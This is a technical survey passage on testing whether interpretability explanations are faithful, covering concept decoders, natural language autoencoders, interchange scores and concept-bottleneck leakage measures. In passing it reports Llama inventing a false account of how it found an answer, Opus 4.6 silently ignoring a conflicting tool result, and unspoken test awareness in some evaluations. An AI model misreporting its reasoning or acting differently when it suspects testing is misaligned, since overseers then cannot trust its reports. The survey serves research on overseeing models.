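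Huang and colleagues intervened on the activations that their explainer, a decoder, reads. They took 58 concepts, such as "trumpets" and "denim", and added a direction for each one to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concept. It named the added concept much more often than Llama itself did. This is good evidence that the explainer's answers respond to what is in the activations, but it does not show that those concepts affect Llama's behaviour in ordinary use.

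### Evidence from the explained model

To test the claim about liability, an experimenter would have to weaken the liability direction in Llama's own activations and see whether Llama refused less often. Weakening a random direction by the same amount would be the control. Huang and colleagues say it is difficult to design an experiment that directly tests why a refusal occurred. Weakening the liability direction could show whether Llama's refusals depend on it, but would not settle whether Llama "genuinely" cares about safety.

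Their best-supported example concerns arithmetic. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Meng and colleagues had earlier suppressed date-related neurons in Llama, and its answers became correct. That experiment changed the explained model, so it supports the claim that dates contribute to the error. But it did not use the decoder's concepts, so it doesn't show that each of them contributes.

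In another test, Llama could name primes such as the 9,950th only when the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked later how it got the answer, Llama tended to invent a clever method, while the decoder more often revealed the shortcut, especially without the bottleneck. Running Llama with and without the shortcut shows that its answer depends on the shortcut. The decoder's statement alone would not show this, because the decoder could be repeating what the prompt said about a shortcut without detecting that Llama had used it.

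### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of concepts with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built theirs from two modified copies of the explained model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a few short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

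L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²].

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Before this training, Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and described what a language model might be processing at the end of each. Training both copies on these descriptions typically brought the FVE to 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor trained on the same texts. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

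The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the starting descriptions, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style also helps keep the text readable.

The FVE also gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what matters most for behaviour. A signal that accounts for 1% of the variance could determine whether a model refuses a request, but an explanation could omit that signal and still score 0.99.

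### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Unlike the concept decoder, the reconstructor lets researchers feed an edited explanation back into the explained model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the verbaliser's text mentions a rabbit repeatedly.

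They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the text. The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

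This intervention on the explained model shows that content at the line break can influence a rhyme several words later. But the formula rescales Δ, so with α = 0.5 the change is half as long as the activation itself, however small the original difference was. A change that large may put the model into an off-distribution state.

Direct patching avoids this amplification by replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, scaled to the original length. It did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan. They suggest that steering only partly succeeded on Opus because the plan has more effect at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or is reconstructed imperfectly, and that direct patching may have failed for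 similar reasons. The Haiku result makes the choice of layer a plausible explanation, although the two experiments also used different models.

A second experiment addressed another concern, that adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation at the end of the formula so that it described a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Steering with the resulting direction produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

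The edit didn't name the intended answer, so the model can't have copied that answer from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a more cautious reading, in which the model responds to the added direction as it would to an instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. Either a belief or a representation of the instructions could affect the choice, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

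### Reconstruction and truth

Most explanations contain many claims, and nobody tests each one by steering the model. A high reconstruction score does not establish that all the claims are true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims. They deleted claims about the input text one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy.

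Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern reflects how close the wording is to the right activation. If a passage is about Korean history, naming the wrong Korean king still helps the reconstructor more than mentioning a recipe. They also point out that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it should have fallen if the objective strongly rewarded the verbaliser for accuracy.

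Denamganaï describes an experiment that more clearly separates whether a description is true from how well it supports reconstruction. Researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one from ordinary starting descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. The false version reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the ordinary version, but a language model judge rated 0.7% of its claims as plausible, against 7.6%. Reinforcement learning had lowered the ordinary version's figure from 21%.

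A difference of 0.02 in FVE thus accompanied a tenfold difference in plausible claims. The absolute percentages depend on the judge and on a fairly small model, so they may not apply to the Claude autoencoders. But the experiment is strong evidence that a good reconstruction score alone does not make an explanation believable.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims a released autoencoder for the same model relied on. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. The original explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a difference of more than 0.05 when changed. Paraphrasing the explanations did little damage, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general subject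 and hardly at all on the details.

The 2% is a lower bound. When tested on a topic that the activations were known to contain, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If it were equally insensitive to the other claims, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. Many of the undetected details may not have been in the activation, in which case the verbaliser invented plausible details to fill gaps.

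### Private codes between the two models

A claim can also affect the reconstruction because its wording has become a code. Suppose a verbaliser writes "blue" whenever an activation represents a high price, and the reconstructor has learned this convention. Changing "blue" to "red" will make the reconstruction worse, even if the text being described mentions no colour. The edit shows that the reconstructor uses the word, but a reader who takes "blue" literally will be wrong about what the activation represents.

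Dingeto found similar codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known, and then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbaliser. In text slots that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still affected it. Swapping the receiver is therefore a useful test for leakage that swapping the message would miss.

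Larger autoencoders show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, shuffled the passages and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from a released Qwen autoencoder. Half the rewrites moved the reconstruction by no more than 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation, though a few moved it by more than 25%. These results suggest that the useful information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. They do not show that each statement is true, since a false statement also has an ordinary meaning.

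As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the explained model with extra predictors that encourage it to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. In the artificial models, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbaliser conveyed only part of it. The method could be useful to developers who know in advance which facts they will want to check. It doesn't explain how the model worked before the extra training, and a fact that a probe can read may still have no effect on the model's output.

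### Identifying an activation without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test rewards an explanation for identifying an activation, not for correctly describing what the activation does. In one of their examples, the explanation contains a list of words that a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and neither would a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class.

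The argument is a sound criticism of the score, though identifying a state and describing it sometimes overlap. If an activation contains a plan to write "rabbit", mentioning the plan tells a reader something important about the activation and also helps to identify it, which can raise the reconstruction score. The score still can't establish that the model goes on to use the plan, because it doesn't depend on what the model does next.

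In a related test, Denamganaï used the released Qwen autoencoder's reconstructor to judge which of two explanations better matched an activation. The explanation written for that activation won all 320 comparisons with explanations written for other conversations. Another language model then changed a single claim in each explanation, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), compared with 50% expected by chance.

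The effect of each change on the reconstruction helps explain this result. The original reconstructions were already about 22 degrees from the true activation, and the table gives the average increase in that error.

| Change to the explanation | Added error |
|---|---|
| Make one claim false | 0.06° |
| Lightly reword it without changing any claim | 1.78° |
| Use the explanation of a different activation | 23.86° |

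A harmless change of wording hurt the score about 30 times as much as a false claim did. Anyone relying on the score would therefore prefer a false statement in the original wording to a true one in different words.

The 60.2% is a flawed measure of how well the reconstructor detects falsehood, because the study assumes that each original explanation is true. Other experiments have found that such explanations contain many false claims. If the original wrongly mentions trademarks, changing "trademark" to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect the score to fall. Checking each original claim against the conversation before changing it would solve this. Denamganaï acknowledges the assumption and the small scale of the experiment, which used one autoencoder and tested only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning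 or why it acted.

An explanation may describe the conversation accurately but reveal little about the model. Denamganaï cites a finding that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written by another model's verbaliser, though it performs worse by roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of the text summarises the prompt, which is the same for both models. Such a summary can identify an activation very well without explaining how the model turned the prompt into an answer.

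### What the developers recommend

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conceded many of the same points in their paper, months before the October criticisms. They say that the objective doesn't require explanations to describe the activation, and that specific claims are often false. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer things the activation doesn't contain. They advise readers to look for themes, to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and to treat explanations as hypotheses to test with other methods.

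One of their cases followed this advice. Opus 4.6 received a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and used a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. The researchers then tested this claim on Opus itself using attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and found that the precomputed answer contributed more than the tool's result.

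Claims about what a model believes are harder to corroborate. The researchers wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could suspect that it was being tested without saying so. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from a representation of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. How often the explanations mentioned testing changed broadly as expected. On 7 of 16 evaluations, the explanations indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, even though the model never expressed any.

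These interventions change the explained system and observe the explainer, so they are good evidence that the explanations track some real difference in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a state registering only that a prompt looks artificial would produce the same results. The researchers themselves don't treat the percentages as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is in a test. To find out whether the state affects behaviour, researchers would also have to change it and see whether the model acts differently, for example, less cautiously.

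Šekrst and Geld propose a general version of this check. An experimenter edits the part of an explanation that says what a state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for that part. If it changes, the experimenter steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

However, this check could pass even if the original explanation was false. Suppose it wrongly says that the model plans to write "rabbit", and an experimenter changes the word to "mouse". The reconstructor can turn any two sentences into a direction, and a strong push towards "mouse" may make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. A better test of the original claim would remove the rabbit content without adding anything else and see whether the model wrote "rabbit" less often. As a control, removing an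 equal amount of unrelated content should not change the rhyme.

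## What scores of partial faithfulness measure

Few explanations pass every test, so researchers usually report a percentage. An explanation that is "80% faithful" might be exactly right for 80% of inputs, slightly wrong for all of them, or right about only one of several routes to the output. In the first case, people need to know which inputs to avoid. The second case may be harmless. In the third, there is a bypass.

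### Three ways to score 80%

Suppose an explanation of a bird classifier implies that changing a bird's wings from red to black raises the score for "scarlet tanager" by 10 points. When an experimenter swaps the wing concept between photographs, the score rises by 8 points on average, or 80% of the predicted change. Three different classifiers could produce this result. The last column shows what happens if the experimenter instead swaps everything except the wing concept.

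| The explanation is | Rise after swapping the channel | Average rise | Rise after swapping everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for 80% of photographs | 10 for 80% of them, 0 for the rest | 8 | 0 for 80% of them, 10 for the rest |
| Wrong about the size of the effect | 8 for all | 8 | 0 for all |
| Right about one of two routes | 8 for all | 8 | 2 for all |

Every row has the same average. Looking at individual photographs distinguishes the first classifier from the other two, and the complement test in the last column distinguishes those two from each other.

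Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) also hides the differences, because it records only whether the final answer matches the prediction. If a 5-point rise is enough to change the answer, the three classifiers score 80%, 100% and 100%. If it takes a 9-point rise, they score 80%, 0% and 0%. An IIA of 80% therefore doesn't mean the explanation accounts for 80% of the effect.

### How the choice of swaps affects IIA

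IIA also depends on which pairs of inputs the experimenter swaps. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look for mechanisms inside language models, tested whether models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, because the units add up to more than 9, and 0 for 30 + 47. If a part of the model holds the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

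Half of the pairs were random. In about half of those, both sums had the same carry, so the swap should change nothing. The non-random pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, had the same tens digits but different carries, so the swap should always change the answer.

The benchmark includes only questions that the model answers correctly. A part that has no effect on the answer would therefore pass whenever the explanation predicts no change, as did the one-bit network that did not use its channel. Such a part would score about 50% on the random pairs, 0% on the others and 25% overall.

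With distributed alignment search, which learns a variable's location, Gemma-2 2B scored 31% on average across layers and 35% at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues regard these scores as chance. Llama-3.1 8B did better, at 54% and 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods can't find.

Subtracting the idle score b makes results easier to compare:

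adjusted IIA = (IIA − b) / (1 − b).

This adjustment can reverse a ranking. In another of the benchmark's tasks, models answer questions about a city's country, continent or language. Half the questions ask about the attribute the experimenter swaps, so an idle part would score about 50%. Gemma's best IIA for a city's country was 67%, slightly above Llama's 65% for the carry. After adjustment, Gemma's score falls to about 34% and Llama's to about 53%.

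Pairs also need to distinguish between rival explanations. In a multiple-choice question, a model might represent the position of the right answer or its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question and second in the source, and both questions label their options A to D. Both explanations predict that the swap will change the answer to B. If the source labels its options W to Z instead, a model that represents the position should answer B, the second label in the base question, while one that represents the letter should answer X.

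Swapping a layer's whole vector at one token is another useful baseline. On easy science questions, this scored 100% for the answer letter at Gemma's best layer, compared with 94% for distributed alignment search. The perfect score is evidence that the answer passes through that location, but not that any separate part of the vector represents it. For the answer's position, the learned features scored 88%, 14 points more than the whole vector.

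### Scores based on the size of the effect

The benchmark scores circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model, by how much of the model's behaviour they reproduce:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, N is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with every connection ablated. If f is 0.8, the circuit reproduces 80% of the effect, regardless of the share of inputs it answers correctly. f can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out connections that normally work against the answer.

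Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers use this measure to find the connections that help with a task, while others want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The benchmark therefore reports two averages over circuits of many sizes, one of f and the other of its distance from 1. If f is 1.2 for half of the sizes and 0.8 for the other half, the first average is 1.0, as it would be if f were always 1, but the second is 0.2. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, random circuits had an average distance of 0.75, compared with 0.02 for the best method.

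### Combining several explanations

Neither kind of score identifies the inputs for which an explanation fails. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) asked in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* whether an IIA of 70% means that an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading. They responded by letting different explanations apply to different inputs.

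GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and learned to do it perfectly. Early layers held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 the model had added all three. In the layers between, explanations such as "this layer holds the sum of the first two" were only partly accurate. The model may have added the numbers in different ways, or finished adding them at different layers, depending on the input.

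A combined explanation assigns each input to one candidate. Some inputs may go to a trivial explanation, which says only that the layer holds the final answer. The trivial explanation had an IIA of 100% at every layer, but it doesn't describe any steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report strength, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial explanation, alongside IIA. They find the groups in five steps:

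1. For each candidate explanation, they draw a graph with one node per input, or 1,000 nodes for the addition task.
2. They swap the relevant variable in both directions between every two inputs. The connection gets a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed.
3. Starting with the best-connected inputs, they build a group for each candidate and stop before its average weight falls below a chosen IIA, such as 0.95.
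4. They keep the largest group, assign it to its candidate and remove its inputs from the graphs.
5. They repeat this with the remaining candidates and assign any leftover inputs to the trivial explanation.

At layer 7, combined explanations covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, all the explanations performed about equally well. People can therefore choose between an accurate explanation of fewer inputs and a rougher one of more inputs.

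The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA of 100%, single explanations covered at most half of the inputs, while combined explanations covered 75% in one case and 88% in another.

The 75% is less impressive because idle parts could reach it too. Suppose the explanation says that a part holds X. Swaps among the 32 inputs for which X is true should change nothing, so an idle part passes them all and covers 50% of the inputs. A second idle part could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, for a total of 75%. The 88% is above this baseline. The addition task is less vulnerable, because with ten equally common values an idle part could cover only 10% of inputs.

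The choice of groups also inflates the score, because the method keeps the inputs for which swaps succeeded. A fairer test would set the rule for assigning inputs to groups first, then test it on new inputs.

### Finding the inputs for which an explanation holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add that test in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. In their graph, two inputs are connected if swaps in both directions succeed for every variable in the explanation. If an explanation holds for a whole group, every two inputs in the group are connected. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so they start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and add others one at a time, as long as at least 98% of the possible connections within the group are present. The explanation therefore holds almost perfectly within a group. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs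 to.

Their first example shows how an explanation can score about 80% by describing only one route. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each of the three statements is true half the time. At one location, the hypothesis that the model stores the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The main group consisted mostly of inputs for which A and B were not both true, and for those inputs the answer equals the value of C.

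A part that held only C would score almost the same. Swapping it would give the wrong answer only when C is false in the source and "A and B" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. This has probability ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 3/16, so the IIA would be about 81%. An idle part would score about 53%. So the 78% is consistent with a part that holds C perfectly but contains no information about A or B.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the explanation as a separate variable and repeated the process, which also revealed A. This recovered the original rule and distinguished it from "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers by different steps.

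In the second example, Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about them. The explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of the possible connections were present overall, but questions about the first three statements or the last one formed a clear group. Classifying new inputs by the statement's position gave a group with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used the model's internal features raised this to 98%.

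This is strong evidence because most swaps within the group should change the answer. If the four positions were equally common, an idle part would pass only about a quarter of them.

The third example concerned how Llama-3.1 8B represents the languages of cities, and the overall IIA was 14.3%. The method found groups dominated by English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned representation separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. However, replacing English with English shouldn't change the answer, so a part of the model that has no effect on the answer would also score 100% within such a group. The 98% is therefore not evidence that the representation affects the model's answers about language.

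### Removing a side-channel

Models with a deliberate side-channel allow a more direct question: how often does the prediction stay the same without it? Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turn this into a score. If c stands for the concepts and z for the contents of the side-channel, the model normally predicts

p(y | x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z).

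In "bottleneck mode", they replace p(z | x) with p(z), the average over the training inputs. The side-channel then carries no information about the particular input. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer:

SIS = E[1(y_x = ȳ_x)],

where y_x is the ordinary prediction and ȳ_x is the prediction in bottleneck mode. Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier gave a margin of error for swaps, also applies to an estimate from n random inputs:

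P(|estimate − SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 inputs, the probability of being off by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%. The paper's example gives a 95% margin of 2 points for 1,000 inputs, but the margin should be 4.3 points, the same as for 1,000 swaps. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,600 inputs.

SIS needs a baseline too. Suppose a model ignores its concepts and relies entirely on the side-channel, so that in bottleneck mode it always gives its most common answer. If it answers "yes" for 90% of inputs with the side-channel on, its SIS is 90%, even though the concepts do nothing. SIS also counts a prediction as unchanged if its probability falls from 99% to 51%. And SIS doesn't detect leakage, because bottleneck mode leaves any hidden information in the concept scores.

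Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy had low scores and used the side-channel even when the concepts were sufficient. In one such task, models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts identified both digits.

They then added a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two modes. On the digit task, models with a flexible receiver became both accurate and independent of the side-channel. Models with a linear receiver could be accurate or independent, but not both. The side-channel made up for the receiver's limitations by supplying combinations of concepts that a linear function can't compute. A low SIS therefore doesn't prove that the list of concepts is incomplete.

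On photographs of celebrities, where the concepts were insufficient, a higher SIS generally meant lower accuracy, but the drop could be small. One linear model that predicted whether a person looked young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also shifted the largest weights from unlabelled side-channel values to concepts such as grey hair.

If removing the side-channel lowers accuracy by d percentage points, at least d% of predictions must have changed, so SIS can't be higher than 100 − d.

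### Side-channel dropout

Another remedy is to switch off the whole side-channel at random during training, so that the receiver has to learn to manage without it. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with a model called CREAM. They measure the result by concept channel importance (CCI):

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s).

The values φ_c and φ_s measure how much the concepts and the side-channel each contribute to prediction quality. Each value is the average of the improvement from adding that source first and the improvement from adding it second. The paper recommends a dropout rate that keeps CCI above 0.5. Higher dropout rates increased CCI, and models with a higher CCI gained more from corrected concepts.

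A model with a CCI above 0.5 can still rely heavily on its side-channel. One task was to recognise ten kinds of clothing from concepts that couldn't distinguish, for example, a T-shirt from a pullover. A classifier given the true concepts was right 60% of the time, while CREAM reached 92.4% with its side-channel. If CREAM could be right at most 60% of the time without the side-channel, removing it would change at least 32% of predictions, so SIS would be at most 68%.

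The two scores can also differ in the other direction. If the concepts and the side-channel are each sufficient for a perfect answer, each gets half the credit and CCI is 0.5. But removing the side-channel doesn't change the answer, so SIS is 100%.

In Debot and Marra's comparison, dropout raised SIS only to the extent that accuracy didn't suffer, and their direct penalty raised it further. This is partly expected, because the penalty targets almost the same quantity that SIS measures. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that CREAM stayed about as accurate as an ordinary network on the clothing task even at very high dropout rates. This is possible because the side-channel is available again after training.

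### Response to edits

Many studies measure how much a model's accuracy changes when someone corrects its concepts. A strong response is evidence that the receiver uses the concepts, but not that it uses nothing else. Suppose a model answers "yes" when either a concept or a hidden value in its side-channel is true, but not both. Changing the concept always changes the answer, so the response to edits is as strong as possible. But the concept alone doesn't determine the answer. If the hidden value is true for 60% of inputs, SIS is only 60%.

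Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, connect the response to edits with how a network organises its filters, the internal units that respond to patterns in an image. They divide the filters into groups and compute two numbers. Group coherence (GC) is high if the filters in each group respond mainly to the same concept, and concept coverage (CC) is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The concept integrity score combines them as CIS = √(GC × CC).

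The researchers compared a standard concept bottleneck, a concept embedding model and a version of the standard bottleneck trained to have more organised filters. On the bird photographs, the standard bottleneck scored 0.500, the embedding model 0.362 and the version with organised filters 0.617. The version with organised filters lost more accuracy than the embedding model when the researchers set concepts to wrong values, and gained more when they corrected the concepts. They describe this as consistent with reduced bypassing, but state explicitly that it is not a direct measurement of leakage.

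That caution is justified, and even the link with bypassing is uncertain. The embedding model passes extra vectors to its receiver, while the other two pass only concept scores. This difference could explain its weaker response to corrections even if the filters played no part. The standard bottleneck also responded to corrections at least as strongly as the version with organised filters, although its integrity score was lower. Each result comes from a single training run.

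The integrity score also depends on how finely the researchers divide the filters into groups. For the version with organised filters, it fell from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64. The score measures only the sender, so it can't establish how the receiver uses the concepts.

### When scores disagree

*Measuring What Matters* contains a clear case where scores disagree. Its energy-based bottleneck had the very low leakage score mentioned earlier, but it predicts the label from an encoding of the image rather than from the concept scores until someone edits a concept.

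Edits give a different impression. In the benchmark's main task, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types using concepts such as head shape. The table gives the models' accuracy when the list of concepts is complete and every correction is right.

| Model | No corrections | At most one concept corrected | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
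| Energy-based bottleneck | 87.3% | 85.0% | 91.0% |

The energy-based model leaks less than the other model and is more accurate without corrections, but a single correction makes it slightly worse on average.

The benchmark also includes a control for experiments with edits, in which models receive their own concept predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding removes the exact scores without changing any of the answers about concepts. When an automated system had supplied the concepts or their labels, rounding reduced accuracy by about as much as inserting the true values did. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing information hidden in the scores rather than from the corrections.

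A weak response can also have a trivial cause. The accuracy of the concept embedding model hardly changed on these automatically produced concepts, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model was ignoring them. The researchers corrected only concepts about which a model was uncertain, and for this model that affected only about 5% of robots.

An ordinary bottleneck can also score perfectly on one measure and terribly on another. It has no side-channel to remove, so its SIS is 100% by definition. Yet on the clothing task, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that an ordinary bottleneck was 91.2% accurate, although the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts was 60%. They count the extra 31 points as leakage. The same calculation would be a poor measure of leakage in CREAM, because its side-channel is meant to supply information that the concepts lack.

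### What to report with each score

The table lists the main scores from this section and earlier ones, with the baselines or other information needed to interpret them.

| Score | Question it answers | What it can miss | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | How often does a swap give the predicted answer? | Which inputs fail, and errors too small to change the answer | The scores for an idle part and for the whole layer, and how the experimenter chose pairs |
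| Strict score | How often does swapping a part outside the explanation leave the output unchanged? | Parts that matter only in combination | Results for swapping several parts together |
| Average distance of circuits from the full model | How closely do circuits reproduce the size of an effect? | Which inputs they get wrong | The distance for random circuits of the same sizes |
| Share of inputs covered at a fixed IIA | For how many inputs does an explanation hold? | Groups in which no swap should change anything | The share an idle part could cover, and results on new inputs |
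| Sidechannel independence score | How often does the prediction stay the same without the side-channel? | Leakage in the concepts, and changes in confidence | The share of the most common prediction, accuracy without the side-channel, and the margin of error |
| Concept channel importance | How much of the predictive value comes from the concepts? | Whether the two sources duplicate each other | Accuracy with each source alone |
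| Concept integrity score | Do the filters for each concept form one coherent group? | Whether the receiver uses the concept | The number of groups, and results from several training runs |
| Gain from corrected concepts | Does the receiver respond to concepts as a person would expect? | Other routes to the output | The number of edits, and accuracy with the model's own concepts rounded |
| Concept-task leakage | Do concept scores reveal more about the label than the true concepts do? | Whether the model uses the scores at all | Accuracy when the receiver gets only the concepts |
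| Mediated effect | How much of an input's influence passes through the written reasoning? | Which part of the text carries it | All four probabilities used in the calculation |
| Fraction of variance explained | How well can a second model rebuild an activation from its description? | False claims, and small signals that affect behaviour | The score for deliberately false descriptions |
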